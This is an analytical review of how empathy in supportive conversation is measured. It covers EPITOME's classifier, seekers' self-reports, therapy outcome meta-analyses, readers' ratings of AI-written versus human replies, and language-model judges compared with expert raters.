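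Rennie and colleagues also examined what the raters were responding to. Counsellors who more often invited the client to talk openly got higher ratings, and the correlation was almost the same whether raters could hear the client (0.39) or not (0.38). Six features of wording and voice together explained about 31 per cent of the variance in ratings in both conditions. They conclude that raters attend more to the counsellor's style than to how a response relates to what the client has just said.

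That may be right, but a more charitable explanation is that the counsellor's replies reveal a good deal about the client, as in "You're having a hard time figuring out what your mother really wants." Good style and good understanding may also go together, in which case raters could judge understanding fairly well from style. Raters can manage with the client's words erased, but they might still notice a response that was wrong for the client. The experiment didn't test this, because every response they heard had been given to the client it was meant for.

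The same applies to removing the post from EPITOME's classifier. In naturally occurring pairs, the reply usually fits the post well enough that the post adds little information, so training on these pairs does little to make a model's scores depend on the post.

### Newer classifiers and language-model judges

The tests published in 2026 don't show that newer classifiers have solved the problem. Jisun used the retrained EPITOME classifier to compare language models' replies to emotional and neutral prompts. For three models, the two groups' scores for emotional reactions differed by 3.5, 3.1 and 4.8 standard deviations. When Jisun replaced every prompt with the same placeholder, the differences were 3.6, 3.1 and 4.5. This check confirmed that the scores reflected the replies, as Jisun intended, but it also means that the prompts contributed almost nothing to the differences.

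A second check, closer to the care-home problem, used 16 pairs of replies that Jisun wrote with identical openings and endings. In the middle, one reply named the seeker's particular experience and the other gave a generic acknowledgement. The classifier gave the specific reply a higher interpretations score in only 11 of the 16 pairs, and the average gap, 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 2, was not statistically significant. Sixteen pairs by one writer is a small sample. Six volunteers compared eight other pairs written to differ in understanding and chose the intended reply only 21 times out of 47, so people may find such contrasts hard to judge too.

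Language-model judges ought to do better, since a model that can hold a conversation has learned that people don't offer condolences for a promotion. It is less certain that they use this knowledge when scoring, because nobody seems to have published a direct swap test of such judges on empathy. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) instead kept the question the same and asked each judge which of two replies was more empathic. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human raters 80 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 78 per cent, and their own smaller evaluators, trained on about 45,000 texts, between 70 and 78 per cent. A judge could do well on this test without reading the question, and Shi and colleagues leave for future work whether their evaluators detect appropriate understanding or only surface warmth.

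*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) offers a loose comparison from research on safety ratings. Extra information explaining a user's request consistently improved language-model judges' ratings on one dataset but had no significant effect on another. Irrelevant information barely affected most judges. So these judges can use context, but it doesn't always change their ratings.

*Appropriateness of Empathy in AI* (2026) proposes building context into the score by estimating how much empathy a message calls for and comparing that with how much the reply supplies. The second estimate depends partly on whether the reply uses specific details from the message, so "I can see why you'd feel anxious about your mom's surgery" would score higher than "That situation sounds stressful". This would penalise stock phrases, but a reply could copy the detail about the surgery and still misjudge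 how the seeker feels about it. The proposal therefore also needs a good measure of whether the reply's meaning fits the message.

*AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) already has the materials for a proper swap test. It places the same spoken sentence in different situations to see whether models change their replies. For example, "Then just give him some money" could be about a struggling relative or a political candidate. For 303 of the recordings, the benchmark has two situations and a reference reply for each. Swapping the two replies would produce 303 sets of four combinations like the one in the table above, and most of the mismatches should be subtler than condolences for a promotion.

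## Do the scores match what the person being helped felt?

Because a classifier learns from annotators' labels, it could take full account of the seeker's post and still give high scores to replies that leave seekers feeling misunderstood. Syed, Iftikhar and colleagues (2024) compared EPITOME scores with seekers' own reports in *Machine and Human Understanding of Empathy in Online Peer Support*.

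The study's conversations came from Cheeseburger Therapy, a website that offers hour-long text chats with laypeople trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). These supporters help seekers replace an unhelpful thought with a better one. The main data are 100 practice sessions between pairs of trainees. In each session, one trainee acted as the supporter and the other talked about something that was really troubling them. Because the seekers knew that their partner was still learning, they may have been more forgiving than a stranger would be.

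A session had about 123 messages. The researchers joined consecutive messages by the same person, which left about 33 exchanges per session, each made up of the seeker's text and the supporter's reply. EPITOME's classifier, trained on the Reddit data, scored each reply from 0 to 2 on every dimension, and the researchers averaged the scores over the session. Afterwards, seekers could fill in a form to say whether they had felt "heard and understood", rate the session on a slider from "suffering" (−1) to "enlightenment" (1), and leave comments.

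### Eighty-five per cent of 72 sessions

Syed and colleagues report that 85 per cent of seekers felt heard and understood, although the average EPITOME score was only 1.69 out of 6. They present the 85 per cent as covering 100 sessions, and at one point count 85 sessions in which the seeker felt heard and 15 in which the seeker did not. But seekers left feedback on only 72 sessions.

The 85 and 15 appear to be percentages rather than counts. The *t*-test comparing the two groups has 70 degrees of freedom, two fewer than the number of sessions, so it covered 72 sessions. If 61 of the 72 seekers felt heard (84.7 per cent) and 11 did not, the published averages and standard deviations give a *t* statistic of 3.24, close to the reported 3.22. Groups of 57 and 15 would give about 3.6.

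With a sample of 72, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that 85 per cent is about 75 to 91 per cent. This assumes that the 28 seekers who gave no feedback would have answered much like the rest, but some may have stayed silent because they didn't want to criticise a fellow trainee. The share for all 100 sessions would be 61 per cent if all 28 had felt unheard and 89 per cent if they had all felt heard.

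### Why a low average proves little

Even with the right denominator, we can't conclude much from the contrast between 85 per cent and 1.69 out of 6. The first is a share of people and the second is an average score, and nobody has established what score a session needs for the seeker to feel heard. To average 6, a supporter would have to express strong warmth, show strong understanding and ask a specific question in every reply. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that EPITOME's creators never made 6 the goal, and that many exchanges were small talk or about problems with the Wi-Fi. A supporter who scored 4 in fourteen exchanges and 0 in the other nineteen would average 1.70.

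The researchers also take the trainees' average of 1.69 as a sign that training works, because they give the average for untrained Reddit users as 1.09. But the 1.09 figure comes from TalkLife. The annotators' labels for the Reddit replies average 1.56, so the trainees' lead is small. The trainees scored higher than the Reddit users on emotional reactions (0.66 against 0.39) and explorations (0.64 against 0.28), but much lower on interpretations (0.39 against 0.90).

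One rater often gives higher scores than another, even when both use the same kind of scale. *A meta-analytic examination of client–therapist perspectives of the working alliance* (Tryon, Blackwell and Hammel) combined 53 studies of the alliance, the working partnership between client and therapist. Clients rated the alliance 0.63 standard deviations higher than therapists did, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.36. A measure can give every session a low score and still rank the sessions correctly, so it is more useful to ask whether seekers felt more heard in sessions with higher EPITOME scores.

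### More questions, fewer seekers who felt heard

Exploration scores were higher when the seeker did not feel heard, the opposite of what an empathy score should show. They averaged 0.95 in those sessions and 0.66 in sessions where the seeker did feel heard (*p* = 0.0019). Because the seeker did not feel heard in only 11 sessions, the size of the difference is uncertain, but its 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly 0.11 to 0.47, excludes zero.

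The classifier scored exploration in these chats as either 0 or 2, never 1, so half the average score is the share of exchanges with a strong exploration. That share is about 48 per cent for an average of 0.95 and 33 per cent for an average of 0.66, or about 16 and 11 exchanges in a session of 33.

Seekers also gave lower slider ratings to sessions with more explorations. Syed and colleagues report a regression slope of *β* = −0.565 with an *R*² of 0.25, so a session with an exploration score one point higher tended to have a slider rating 0.565 lower. For the 0.29-point gap between the two groups, that comes to about 0.16 on a slider that runs from −1 to 1. With only one predictor, *R*² is the square of the correlation, so the correlation is about −0.5. The researchers call the relation weak, but that is a fairly strong correlation for this kind of data. Emotional reactions and interpretations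 had almost no relation to the slider ratings (*R*² of 0.01 and 0.00).

Syed and colleagues suggest that too many questions can make a seeker feel less understood. Some of the seekers' comments support this. One wanted more space to explore what was coming up, and another got confused and asked for one question at a time. However, only 4 of the 60 comments were complaints about the number of questions. Poor understanding could also lead to more questions, since a supporter who hasn't grasped the problem has more to ask about. The seeker in the session with the second-highest exploration score felt heard, so frequent questions don't always do harm.

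Seekers on TalkLife may have liked strong explorations less often because they replied to them instead, but that doesn't explain the answers on a form that people fill in after the conversation. Whatever the cause, every exploration raises a supporter's total EPITOME score, while in these sessions more explorations went with a worse experience.

### Checking the classifier by hand

These results depend on the accuracy of the classifier's labels. To check the labels, two of the researchers scored 100 randomly chosen exchanges by EPITOME's rules. The table shows the percentage of exchanges on which each pair of raters agreed. For the classifier in these chats, it shows the average of its agreement with each researcher.

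| Dimension | Classifier, as published for Reddit | Classifier, in these chats | The two researchers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 79.4 | 76.5 | 80 |
| Interpretations | 84.0 | 55.5 | 79 |
| Explorations | 92.6 | 70.0 | 83 |

Syed and colleagues consider this performance high, since a random choice among three levels would be right 33 per cent of the time. But some levels are much more common than others. For interpretations, the classifier's kappas with the two researchers were 0.27 and 0.18. From these, we estimate that chance alone would produce agreement on 41 to 44 per cent of exchanges, so 55.5 per cent is a poor result.

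The classifier gave no 1s for interpretations either, probably because weak examples were rare in the Reddit data. It scored the one-word reply "helpful?" as a strong exploration and sometimes scored "haha" or "absolutely" as a strong interpretation. It often gave real interpretations a 0 and added a point for emotional reactions instead.

Because of these mistakes, a high exploration score may mean only that the supporter asked many questions, whether or not they were about the seeker's feelings. We can conclude very little from the lack of a relation between interpretations and the slider, because the classifier was so bad at finding interpretations. Averaging over 33 exchanges reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct the classifier's tendency to count understanding as warmth.

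In a second check, the researchers ignored the rules and judged how far each reply conveyed the kind of empathy they knew from their CBT training. Their agreement with the classifier on interpretations fell to 35 per cent. They felt that "give me a moment to read through what you have shared" showed a wish to understand, although EPITOME gives no points for it. The spelling of one supporter's "riiiiiiiight" conveyed strong fellow feeling. Without written rules, however, the researchers agreed with each other on only 55 per cent of emotional reactions, so their judgements are an unreliable standard too.

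### What seekers said mattered

In their comments, seekers mentioned several things that EPITOME doesn't score and some that it does. The most common topic was validation, meaning that the supporter accepts the seeker's feelings as understandable. Seekers described it as either present or missing in 23 of the 60 comments. Some felt validated when the supporter described a similar experience, which can score a 2 on EPITOME. One seeker thought that a few phrases such as "I hear you" would have helped a lot, which is some evidence that stock phrases can help, at least when a supporter has offered nothing warmer.

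The same seeker praised their supporter for checking that they had understood, but felt that "the element of empathy and care" was missing. Another didn't fully accept the supporter's analysis of their thinking, yet felt understood because the supporter had been through something similar. In these two cases, how much empathy the seeker felt depended more on warmth or shared experience than on accurate analysis.

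Other complaints were about the whole session. Eight comments described pressure to follow the CBT method. Some seekers felt rushed, and one suggested slowing down at the start to build a connection. Seekers who had not felt heard most often complained that the supporter had missed their main concern (seven people).

Scores for single replies would probably miss that last failure. *Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from therapy. Mark, a struggling actor, came to a therapist in a panic. She reflected his fear well, and he agreed eagerly. But over the first few sessions he kept suggesting that his relationship with his parents had something to do with his fear, and she missed this because her approach didn't focus on the past. A rater who read one exchange at a time could have given her high marks even though she was missing what Mark wanted to talk about.

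### Is empathy "not a quantifiable metric"?

Syed and colleagues conclude that empathy "is not a quantifiable metric", especially over a whole session. A simpler explanation for much of what they found is that the classifier was trained on single replies to forum posts, which tend to be self-contained, but applied to live chats. In a live chat, a supporter may show understanding in six short messages spread over ten minutes, and the classifier scores each exchange without the ones before it.

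The researchers' ratings support this explanation. When the two researchers applied EPITOME's rules to the same messages, they agreed with kappas of 0.67 to 0.73, about as well as the original annotators. People could evidently score expressed empathy in these chats, even though the classifier couldn't do it reliably. The seekers' answers were also numerical, and the researchers needed them to detect the mismatch. The researchers also propose retraining models on seekers' self-reports, which would make little sense if empathy couldn't be quantified at all.

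Another explanation, from the Brown computer science department's blog (Brown CS, 2024), is that the models favour "flawless sentence structures" over human nuance. The published error analysis gives little support for this, because it shows the classifier rewarding "helpful?" and "haha", neither of which is a polished sentence.

The researchers' narrower objection, to reducing empathy to one number per reply, holds up better. The results for explorations suggest that a more accurate classifier wouldn't remove this problem. If seekers want some questions but not too many, a total that rises with every question will mislead, however well a model detects them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have people score entire sessions by EPITOME's rules and compare those scores with the seekers' reports. If the human scores matched the reports, most of the discrepancy would come from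 the classifier; otherwise, the scoring rules themselves would need to change.

### Whose rating predicts benefit?

Therapy researchers have for decades compared empathy ratings from clients, observers and therapists by how well they predict the client's later improvement. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined 82 samples with 6,138 clients. Empathy correlated with outcome at 0.28 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33), or about 8 per cent of the variance. Ratings by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcome better than "empathic accuracy", which measures how well therapists guess their clients' answers about themselves. Mad in America, a mental health webzine, reports that clients' ratings predicted outcome best and that the researchers advise therapists to ask clients regularly how well understood they feel.

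The 2011 meta-analysis by largely the same team, which covered 59 samples, gives a figure for each perspective.

| Whose view of empathy | Correlation with outcome | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Client | 0.32 | 38 |
| Outside observer | 0.25 | 27 |
| Therapist | 0.20 | 11 |
| Empathic accuracy | 0.08 | 5 |

Clients' empathy ratings predicted outcome best, as Barrett-Lennard expected, but their lead over observers' and therapists' ratings was not statistically significant. Part of that lead may come from clients rating both the empathy and the outcome. A client who is pleased with therapy in general will tend to rate everything highly, and the 2011 meta-analysis notes that some outcome measures, such as satisfaction, overlap somewhat with empathy itself. It also cites an earlier review in which empathy ratings, mostly by clients, correlated at 0.53 with ratings of the therapist's positive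 regard, so clients may partly be reporting how much they felt liked. None of these studies can rule out that clients feel better understood because they are improving.

Studies of the alliance between therapist and client also suggest that it doesn't matter much who does the rating. Across the more than 300 studies summarised in Flückiger (2018), a better alliance was associated with a better outcome, whether clients, therapists or observers rated it.

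Clinicians' ratings of their own empathy can still be a poor guide to what patients perceive. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, both sides rated how much empathy the clinician had expressed. Patients gave an average of 85 and clinicians 62, and the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.12. Patients who perceived more empathy were less anxious after the consultation and more satisfied with it, while the clinicians' ratings predicted neither. Here too, patients supplied both the empathy ratings and the answers about anxiety and satisfaction.

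Clients' ratings may also depend more on the particular relationship than on the therapist. In *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health*, clients who reported a stronger alliance than their therapist's other clients tended to do better, but therapists whose clients generally reported a strong alliance didn't have better outcomes than other therapists. If perceived empathy works the same way, a supporter's average rating could be a poor substitute for asking the person they are talking to.

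### Judging quality and counting techniques

The observers' correlation of 0.25 gives some support to Sharma and colleagues' decision to score expressed empathy instead of asking seekers, since it shows that trained outsiders can pick up something related to outcomes. But according to Mad in America, the 2018 team looked for measures of how good a therapist's empathy was and left out those that only recorded whether empathic responses occurred. EPITOME's classifier is closer to the kind they left out, particularly when it gives "helpful?" full marks.

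Evidence on the second kind is much less encouraging. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, 2023) reports a meta-analysis of reflections, in which a therapist restates what the client has said. Using reflections did not in itself make therapy more effective, and the researchers stress timing, delivery and adjustment to the client. This makes the Cheeseburger Therapy result less surprising, since questions can also help or annoy depending on when they are asked.

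In *Emotional Expression and Empathy in an Online Peer Support Platform*, Weisberg, Daniels and Bar-Kalifa (2023) studied written support, which suits EPITOME better. They coded 7,646 posts from an online peer-support platform for the emotions seekers expressed and for supporters' empathic concern, personal distress, interpretation and exploration. They had expected concern, interpretation and exploration all to predict better emotions in seekers. Only empathic concern did, predicting more positive emotion. Interpretation and exploration, the two cognitive kinds of empathy, predicted more negative emotion.

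This probably doesn't mean that understanding people makes them feel worse. The researchers coded what seekers wrote, and someone who has just been asked a good question about their grief may write about it more openly, which a therapist would often count as progress. In Barrett-Lennard's cycle, too, a person who feels understood usually goes on to say more. Seekers also influenced supporters, who offered more concern and explored less when seekers expressed more positive emotion. Still, if warmth and understanding predict opposite changes in what seekers write, adding them into one total will hide both relations.

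### Newer studies that ask the recipient

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 bring recipients' ratings into the comparison in different ways, and a fourth offers data for a better test.

In *Are You Really Empathic?*, Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2025) compared listeners' reports of their own empathy with speakers' ratings of it in spoken conversation. In 34 pairings, one person described an emotional experience and another responded naturally. Speakers then rated the listener's empathy, while listeners reported their empathy in that conversation and filled in the Toronto questionnaire, which measures trait empathy. Speakers gave listeners with more trait empathy better ratings on items such as "showed care and compassion", but not on "fully understood my issues". The empathy listeners reported for the conversation itself was not significantly related to their ratings on any item.

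This would suggest that a warm disposition comes across more reliably than a momentary feeling, but the evidence is thin. The 34 pairings involved only 18 people, and the same listener often appeared more than once. The researchers emphasise that the significant effects were large, but any significant effect would have counted as large. With 34 pairings divided into four groups, an effect had to reach about 0.16 on their measure to be significant, and they call anything above 0.14 large.

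Outside readers' ratings don't match recipients' views very well either. When Kumar and colleagues compared seekers' own reports with other people's ratings, the median weighted kappa was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for communication experts. Part of the mismatch arises because most seekers chose ratings near the top of the scale. Kappa, unlike a correlation, falls when one rater is consistently stricter than another, even if both rank the replies the same way. The low figure for experts therefore doesn't prove that they misjudged which replies worked best.

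*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports a result that makes it harder to rely on recipients' judgments alone. The researchers built three versions of a chatbot that coaches people to exercise, and had Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro score 237 of its conversations. The version based on a clinical framework of empathy scored highest overall by EPITOME's criteria. Users struggled to tell the levels of empathy apart, but the researchers conclude that users benefited from the more empathic coaching.

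If that is right, expressed empathy can help people who don't notice it, contrary to Barrett-Lennard's view that it works only by making the client feel understood. But the clinical framework may also have made the chatbot a better coach in other ways, such as setting suitable goals. The researchers describe the mismatch as a familiar gap between experts and non-experts. That explanation makes sense for judgments of technique, but users who don't feel better understood aren't mistaken about how they feel.

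Most of these comparisons have only one rating for a whole conversation, so they can't show which reply made someone feel heard. *SENSE-7* (2025) had users rate an AI system's empathy turn by turn on seven dimensions, then tested whether GPT-4o could estimate the overall score on 672 conversations. That score averages the seven ratings within each turn and then averages the turns, so a reply to small talk counts as much as a reply to terrible news. With the separate ratings, researchers could try other rules, such as giving more weight to turns where the user disclosed something painful, and check which one best predicts whether people felt understood at the end.

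## Are readers and language models better judges of empathy?

Asking recipients to rate replies is slow and sometimes unkind, and EPITOME's classifier makes too many mistakes to replace them. Researchers now often use ratings from readers who took no part in the exchange, or from a language-model judge, which is a language model that scores each reply using a written rubric. Both can interpret wording they have never seen before, which is an improvement on matching stock phrases. But neither is the person who needed support, so their ratings measure expressed empathy or, at best, give an informed guess at perceived empathy.

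### Readers prefer the machine's replies

Readers usually rate replies by language models as more empathic than replies by people. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, from April 2026, contains a typical comparison. Twenty-seven people with degrees in psychology or a related field and three language models answered 101 Reddit posts. Five hundred readers, who didn't know who had written each reply, each rated between four and eight replies from 1 to 5. The human replies averaged 3.71, compared with 4.14 for Llama 3.1, 4.18 for GPT-4 Turbo and 4.20 for Qwen 2.5. Length can't explain the gap, because the human replies averaged 234 words, while Llama's averaged 147 and Qwen's 166.

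The study compares its result with a pooled estimate from Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Empathy*. They combined 19 effects, all of which favoured AI, and got Hedges' *g* of 0.54. The accompanying *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* draws on both published papers and preprints. Hedges' *g* expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

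*g* = *J* × (*M*(AI) − *M*(human)) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings, pooled over the two groups, and *J* = 1 − 3/(4*N* − 9) is a small correction for sample size. With *N* = 100, *J* is 0.992. Dividing by *s* lets researchers combine studies that used different rating scales.

If ratings follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.54 means that the average AI reply is rated higher than about 71 per cent of human replies, and that a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65 per cent of the time. The standardised differences in the April 2026 study were smaller, between 0.37 and 0.45.

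*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that readers preferred AI replies even to those of trained crisis responders, including when they knew which replies were written by AI.

### The template behind the ratings

The April 2026 study also examined what the models had written. Annotators marked which of ten tactics each phrase used, and the researchers gave each tactic a letter. For example, a made-up reply to the message about the care home might read, "I'm so sorry. Leaving your dad there must have been painful, and anyone would feel torn. Try visiting at the same time each week, since a routine often helps new residents settle." It contains an emotional expression (X), a paraphrase (P), validation (V), advice (A) and information (I), which gives the string XPVAI.

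The researchers then looked for patterns that fit many such strings. Their shortest one is

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

A question mark makes a letter optional, and a plus sign allows one or more letters from the brackets in any order. A reply that fits the pattern may open with an emotional expression and must then paraphrase or validate. It may add another emotional expression or encouragement (E), and must then go on to advice, information or more paraphrasing. XPVAI fits, but the line about the empty house doesn't, because it is a single paraphrase with nothing after it.

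A short pattern fits many replies but covers only the beginning of each, and lengthening it to cover more makes it fit fewer replies. The researchers balanced coverage against fit by using a computer search and reading the data themselves. In the longest version, a reply alternates between giving advice or information and offering comfort, encouragement or a more hopeful view of the situation. A reply that stops earlier still counts if a shorter version covers all of it.

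They developed the template on the first set of replies and tested it on a second set, in which three newer models answered 1,000 other Reddit posts. The human replies in the second set were each post's top-voted comment of at least 100 words. The table gives percentages for the longest version.

| Writers | Replies that fit | Average share of a fitting reply covered |
|---|---|---|
| First set: psychology graduates | 40.3 | 81.7 |
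| First set: GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| First set: Llama 3.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 |
| First set: Qwen 2.5 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| Second set: Reddit users | 6.4 | 90.3 |
| Second set: GPT-4o | 68.9 | 87.7 |
| Second set: Llama 3.3 | 82.9 | 91.3 |
| Second set: Qwen 3 | 59.9 | 81.1 |

The template is a good fit for models it wasn't built from, but the figure for Reddit users exaggerates how varied people are, because the template has no place for talking about one's own experience. Sixty-eight per cent of the Reddit users did this, compared with none of the models in the first set, and an early "I went through this with my mum" is enough to break the match. The template is also fairly loose, so two replies can fit it with few words in common, and the paraphrases usually refer to details of the post. The researchers call the template a description, not a criticism.

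Each reader saw at most eight replies, to different posts and from a mixture of writers, so they had little more chance of spotting a repeated template than someone who rates a single reply from Lee and colleagues' two-reply program. Someone who confides in the same chatbot every evening will read hundreds of replies. The researchers who found the template expect it to become noticeable after several interactions, but they didn't test this. A study could do so by having each reader rate twenty replies by a single writer in a row and checking whether ratings fall faster for replies by models than for replies by people.

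### Understanding, concern and shared feeling

A single rating also doesn't show which kind of empathy readers have in mind. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that separated the kinds, with 641 and 500 participants after exclusions. Participants read advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it by people and half by GPT-4. The researchers picked the 50 texts from each source that earlier readers found most human. Labels led some participants to believe that a person had written everything they read, and others that an AI had.

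GPT-4's advice scored higher than the human texts on cognitive empathy, measured by whether the author seemed to detect the friend's emotional state (4.08 against 3.56 in the first experiment, 4.17 against 3.50 in the second). It also scored higher on motivational empathy, the wish to help (4.23 against 3.92, then 4.28 against 3.93). Neither experiment found a significant difference in emotional empathy, though the human texts scored slightly higher under every label in the first.

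Festor and colleagues suggest that shared feeling may be hard for a machine to convey in words alone. A simpler possible explanation is the wording of their item, which was whether the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee". A writer can most easily show this by describing a break-up of their own, so a warm reply without such a story could score low on this item even if it would comfort the advisee.

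The labels also affected the scores, though less than the texts did. In the second experiment, GPT-4's advice scored 0.59 points higher than people's on overall quality, whatever the label. The AI label lowered the overall quality score by 0.31 points, whether GPT-4 or a person had written the text, and lowered the emotional empathy score from 3.41 to 3.08.

Festor and colleagues describe the evidence for a bias against AI as limited, but that conclusion depends partly on their strict threshold for significance (*p* < 0.01). The label's effect on motivational empathy narrowly missed it, at *p* = 0.012. In the first experiment, which found no significant label effects, the researchers excluded almost a third of the original participants because they couldn't recall what the instructions had said about authorship. The rest may not have paid much attention to the label either.

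### Rating one source higher and choosing the other

Outside experiments, people usually choose whom to confide in. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether to receive a reply from a human or from ChatGPT, then had them rate the reply they received. In three of the four studies, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives and received replies written for them.

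| Study | Situations | Writers of the human replies | Chose human (%) | AI's lead in ratings (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagined | Research assistants | 57.1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | Imagined | Research assistants | 57.8 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Imagined | Selected writers, including crisis responders | 62.1 | 0.18 |
| 4 | Participants' own | Online participants | 58.4 | 0.26 |

The fourth study is the most relevant to perceived empathy because the recipients themselves rated the replies. They also felt more heard by the AI replies, again by 0.26 points. The result depends heavily on the human writers. In the third study, the AI's lead over carefully selected replies was about a fifth of its lead over replies by research assistants.

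The two findings that Wenger and colleagues call a paradox can both be true, because participants choose a source based on what they expect from it but rate a particular reply after reading it. In the fourth study, participants made all their choices before reading any replies. In the other three, they read a reply after each choice and could have switched to AI, but overall they still chose people more often. The preference was modest, and in the first and fourth studies about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time.

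The ratings may also reflect differences in the problems participants shared. Participants saw an AI reply only when they had asked for one, so they may have taken different kinds of problems to AI than to people. Someone might ask ChatGPT about a dispute with an employer but talk to a person about a bereavement. Random assignment would have avoided this, but it would also have removed the choice the researchers wanted to study.

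### Wording, effort or the identity of the source

The simplest explanation for the higher ratings is that the models write better supportive messages. Readers prefer the models' texts without knowing who wrote them, and in Festor and colleagues' experiments the preference held when the texts had false labels. But wording can't explain why people choose a human, since participants rated the human replies lower and, in the fourth study, chose before reading any replies.

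A second explanation is effort. Perry (2026), in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, argues that empathy is valuable partly because giving it is demanding, so a reply from a machine loses credibility. Wenger and colleagues found partial support for this. In their second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with a rise of 1.00 in rated empathy for human replies, but only 0.59 for AI replies. Yet participants thought more effort had gone into the AI replies, the opposite of what we would expect from Perry's argument. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger says it is unclear whether people really perceived effort or answered as if the AI were human. People may also infer effort from quality, in which case effort explains little by itself.

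The third explanation, from *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), is that recipients can learn something about future closeness and commitment from human empathy, but much less from automated empathy. This would explain both the AI label's penalty and the preference for human replies. But the human writers in Wenger and colleagues' studies were strangers whom participants had no reason to expect to meet again. People may be applying a habit from ordinary friendships, or they may be generally reluctant to use AI for personal matters, as Wenger and colleagues also suggest.

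No study in this group compared a chatbot with a participant's own friend, so the ratings show only how AI compares with strangers. Comparing it with friends would be a better test. In the same Q&A, Cameron says he might accept less skilful empathy from someone he knows really well.

### How closely a model agrees with experts

In a 2025 study, Kumar and colleagues compared experts, crowdworkers and language models as judges of empathy. They took 50 conversations from each of four datasets and used each dataset's own rubric, with 21 items across the four. The prompt explained empathic communication to the models and gave three examples with expert scores. Most of the model results come from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

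Their weighted kappa compares the gaps between two raters' scores with the gaps that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − *D*(observed) / *D*(chance)

*D* is the average squared gap, so a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. If *D* is 0.4, and would be 1.0 if the scores were paired at random, kappa is 0.6. The table shows 14 of the 21 items, with the median of the three possible pairs of experts.

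| Rubric | Item | Experts with each other | Model with experts | Crowdworkers with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | Empathy | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| EPITOME | Emotional reactions | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| EPITOME | Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| EPITOME | Explorations | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Perceived Empathy | Understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Perceived Empathy | Validated | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
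| Perceived Empathy | Cared for | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Perceived Empathy | Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Lend an Ear | Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Lend an Ear | Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Lend an Ear | Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Lend an Ear | Giving advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Lend an Ear | Turning to oneself | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
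| Lend an Ear | Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Over all 21 items, the median was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the model and the experts, and 0.33 between crowdworkers and the experts. Agreement was highest on behaviour that anyone can point to, such as a question or a piece of advice. These are good results for the model. On EPITOME's interpretations it reached 0.59, whereas EPITOME's own classifier had managed only 0.18 and 0.27 with the two researchers who checked it on live chats. (The chats were harder, and those kappas were unweighted.)

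The comparison with experts slightly favors the model, because Kumar and colleagues compared single experts with each other but compared the model with the median of all three experts, which is less noisy. If single experts correlate with each other at *r*, a fourth expert should correlate with the average of three at *r*√3 / √(1 + 2*r*). For *r* = 0.58, that is 0.68. This estimate is rough because it treats kappa as a correlation and the median as an average, but it suggests that Gemini was somewhat less reliable than a fourth expert would have been. The three experts also co-wrote the study, and the prompt contained the researchers' own account of good empathic communication, so the model had more help than the crowdworkers in scoring as the experts would.

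The weakest item is worrying because a judge that misses dismissive replies could approve a chatbot that brushes people off. Crowdworkers did no better. In 48 per cent of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the seeker's emotions or shown understanding. Kumar and colleagues used model judges for all six Lend an Ear items in their later coaching experiment and reported that the AI coach reduced dismissive behaviour by 0.43 standard deviations. That result is less secure than the one for encouraging elaboration, for which the judge's agreement with experts had been 0.86.

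The crowdworkers' scores are also relevant to the studies of AI replies, because the readers in those studies were mostly untrained too. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 items. Rating every reply more generously wouldn't favour AI over people, but if untrained readers reward a kind tone more than experts do, they may favour whichever writer uses it most consistently.

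### Why experts can't stand in for recipients

In the Perceived Empathy data, people described a difficult situation, received a reply and rated how heard it made them feel. The experts predicted these ratings, for example by estimating how far a reply would make the person feel understood. The experts agreed with one another fairly well (0.60 for "understood") but hardly at all with the recipients (0.11).

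A model can therefore agree with experts and still predict recipients' feelings poorly. Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.6 with the experts' scores, which correlate at 0.11 with the recipients'. The model's correlation with recipients could then be anywhere from −0.73 to 0.86. Unless experts predict recipients' feelings well, testing a judge against them reveals almost nothing about how well the judge does so.

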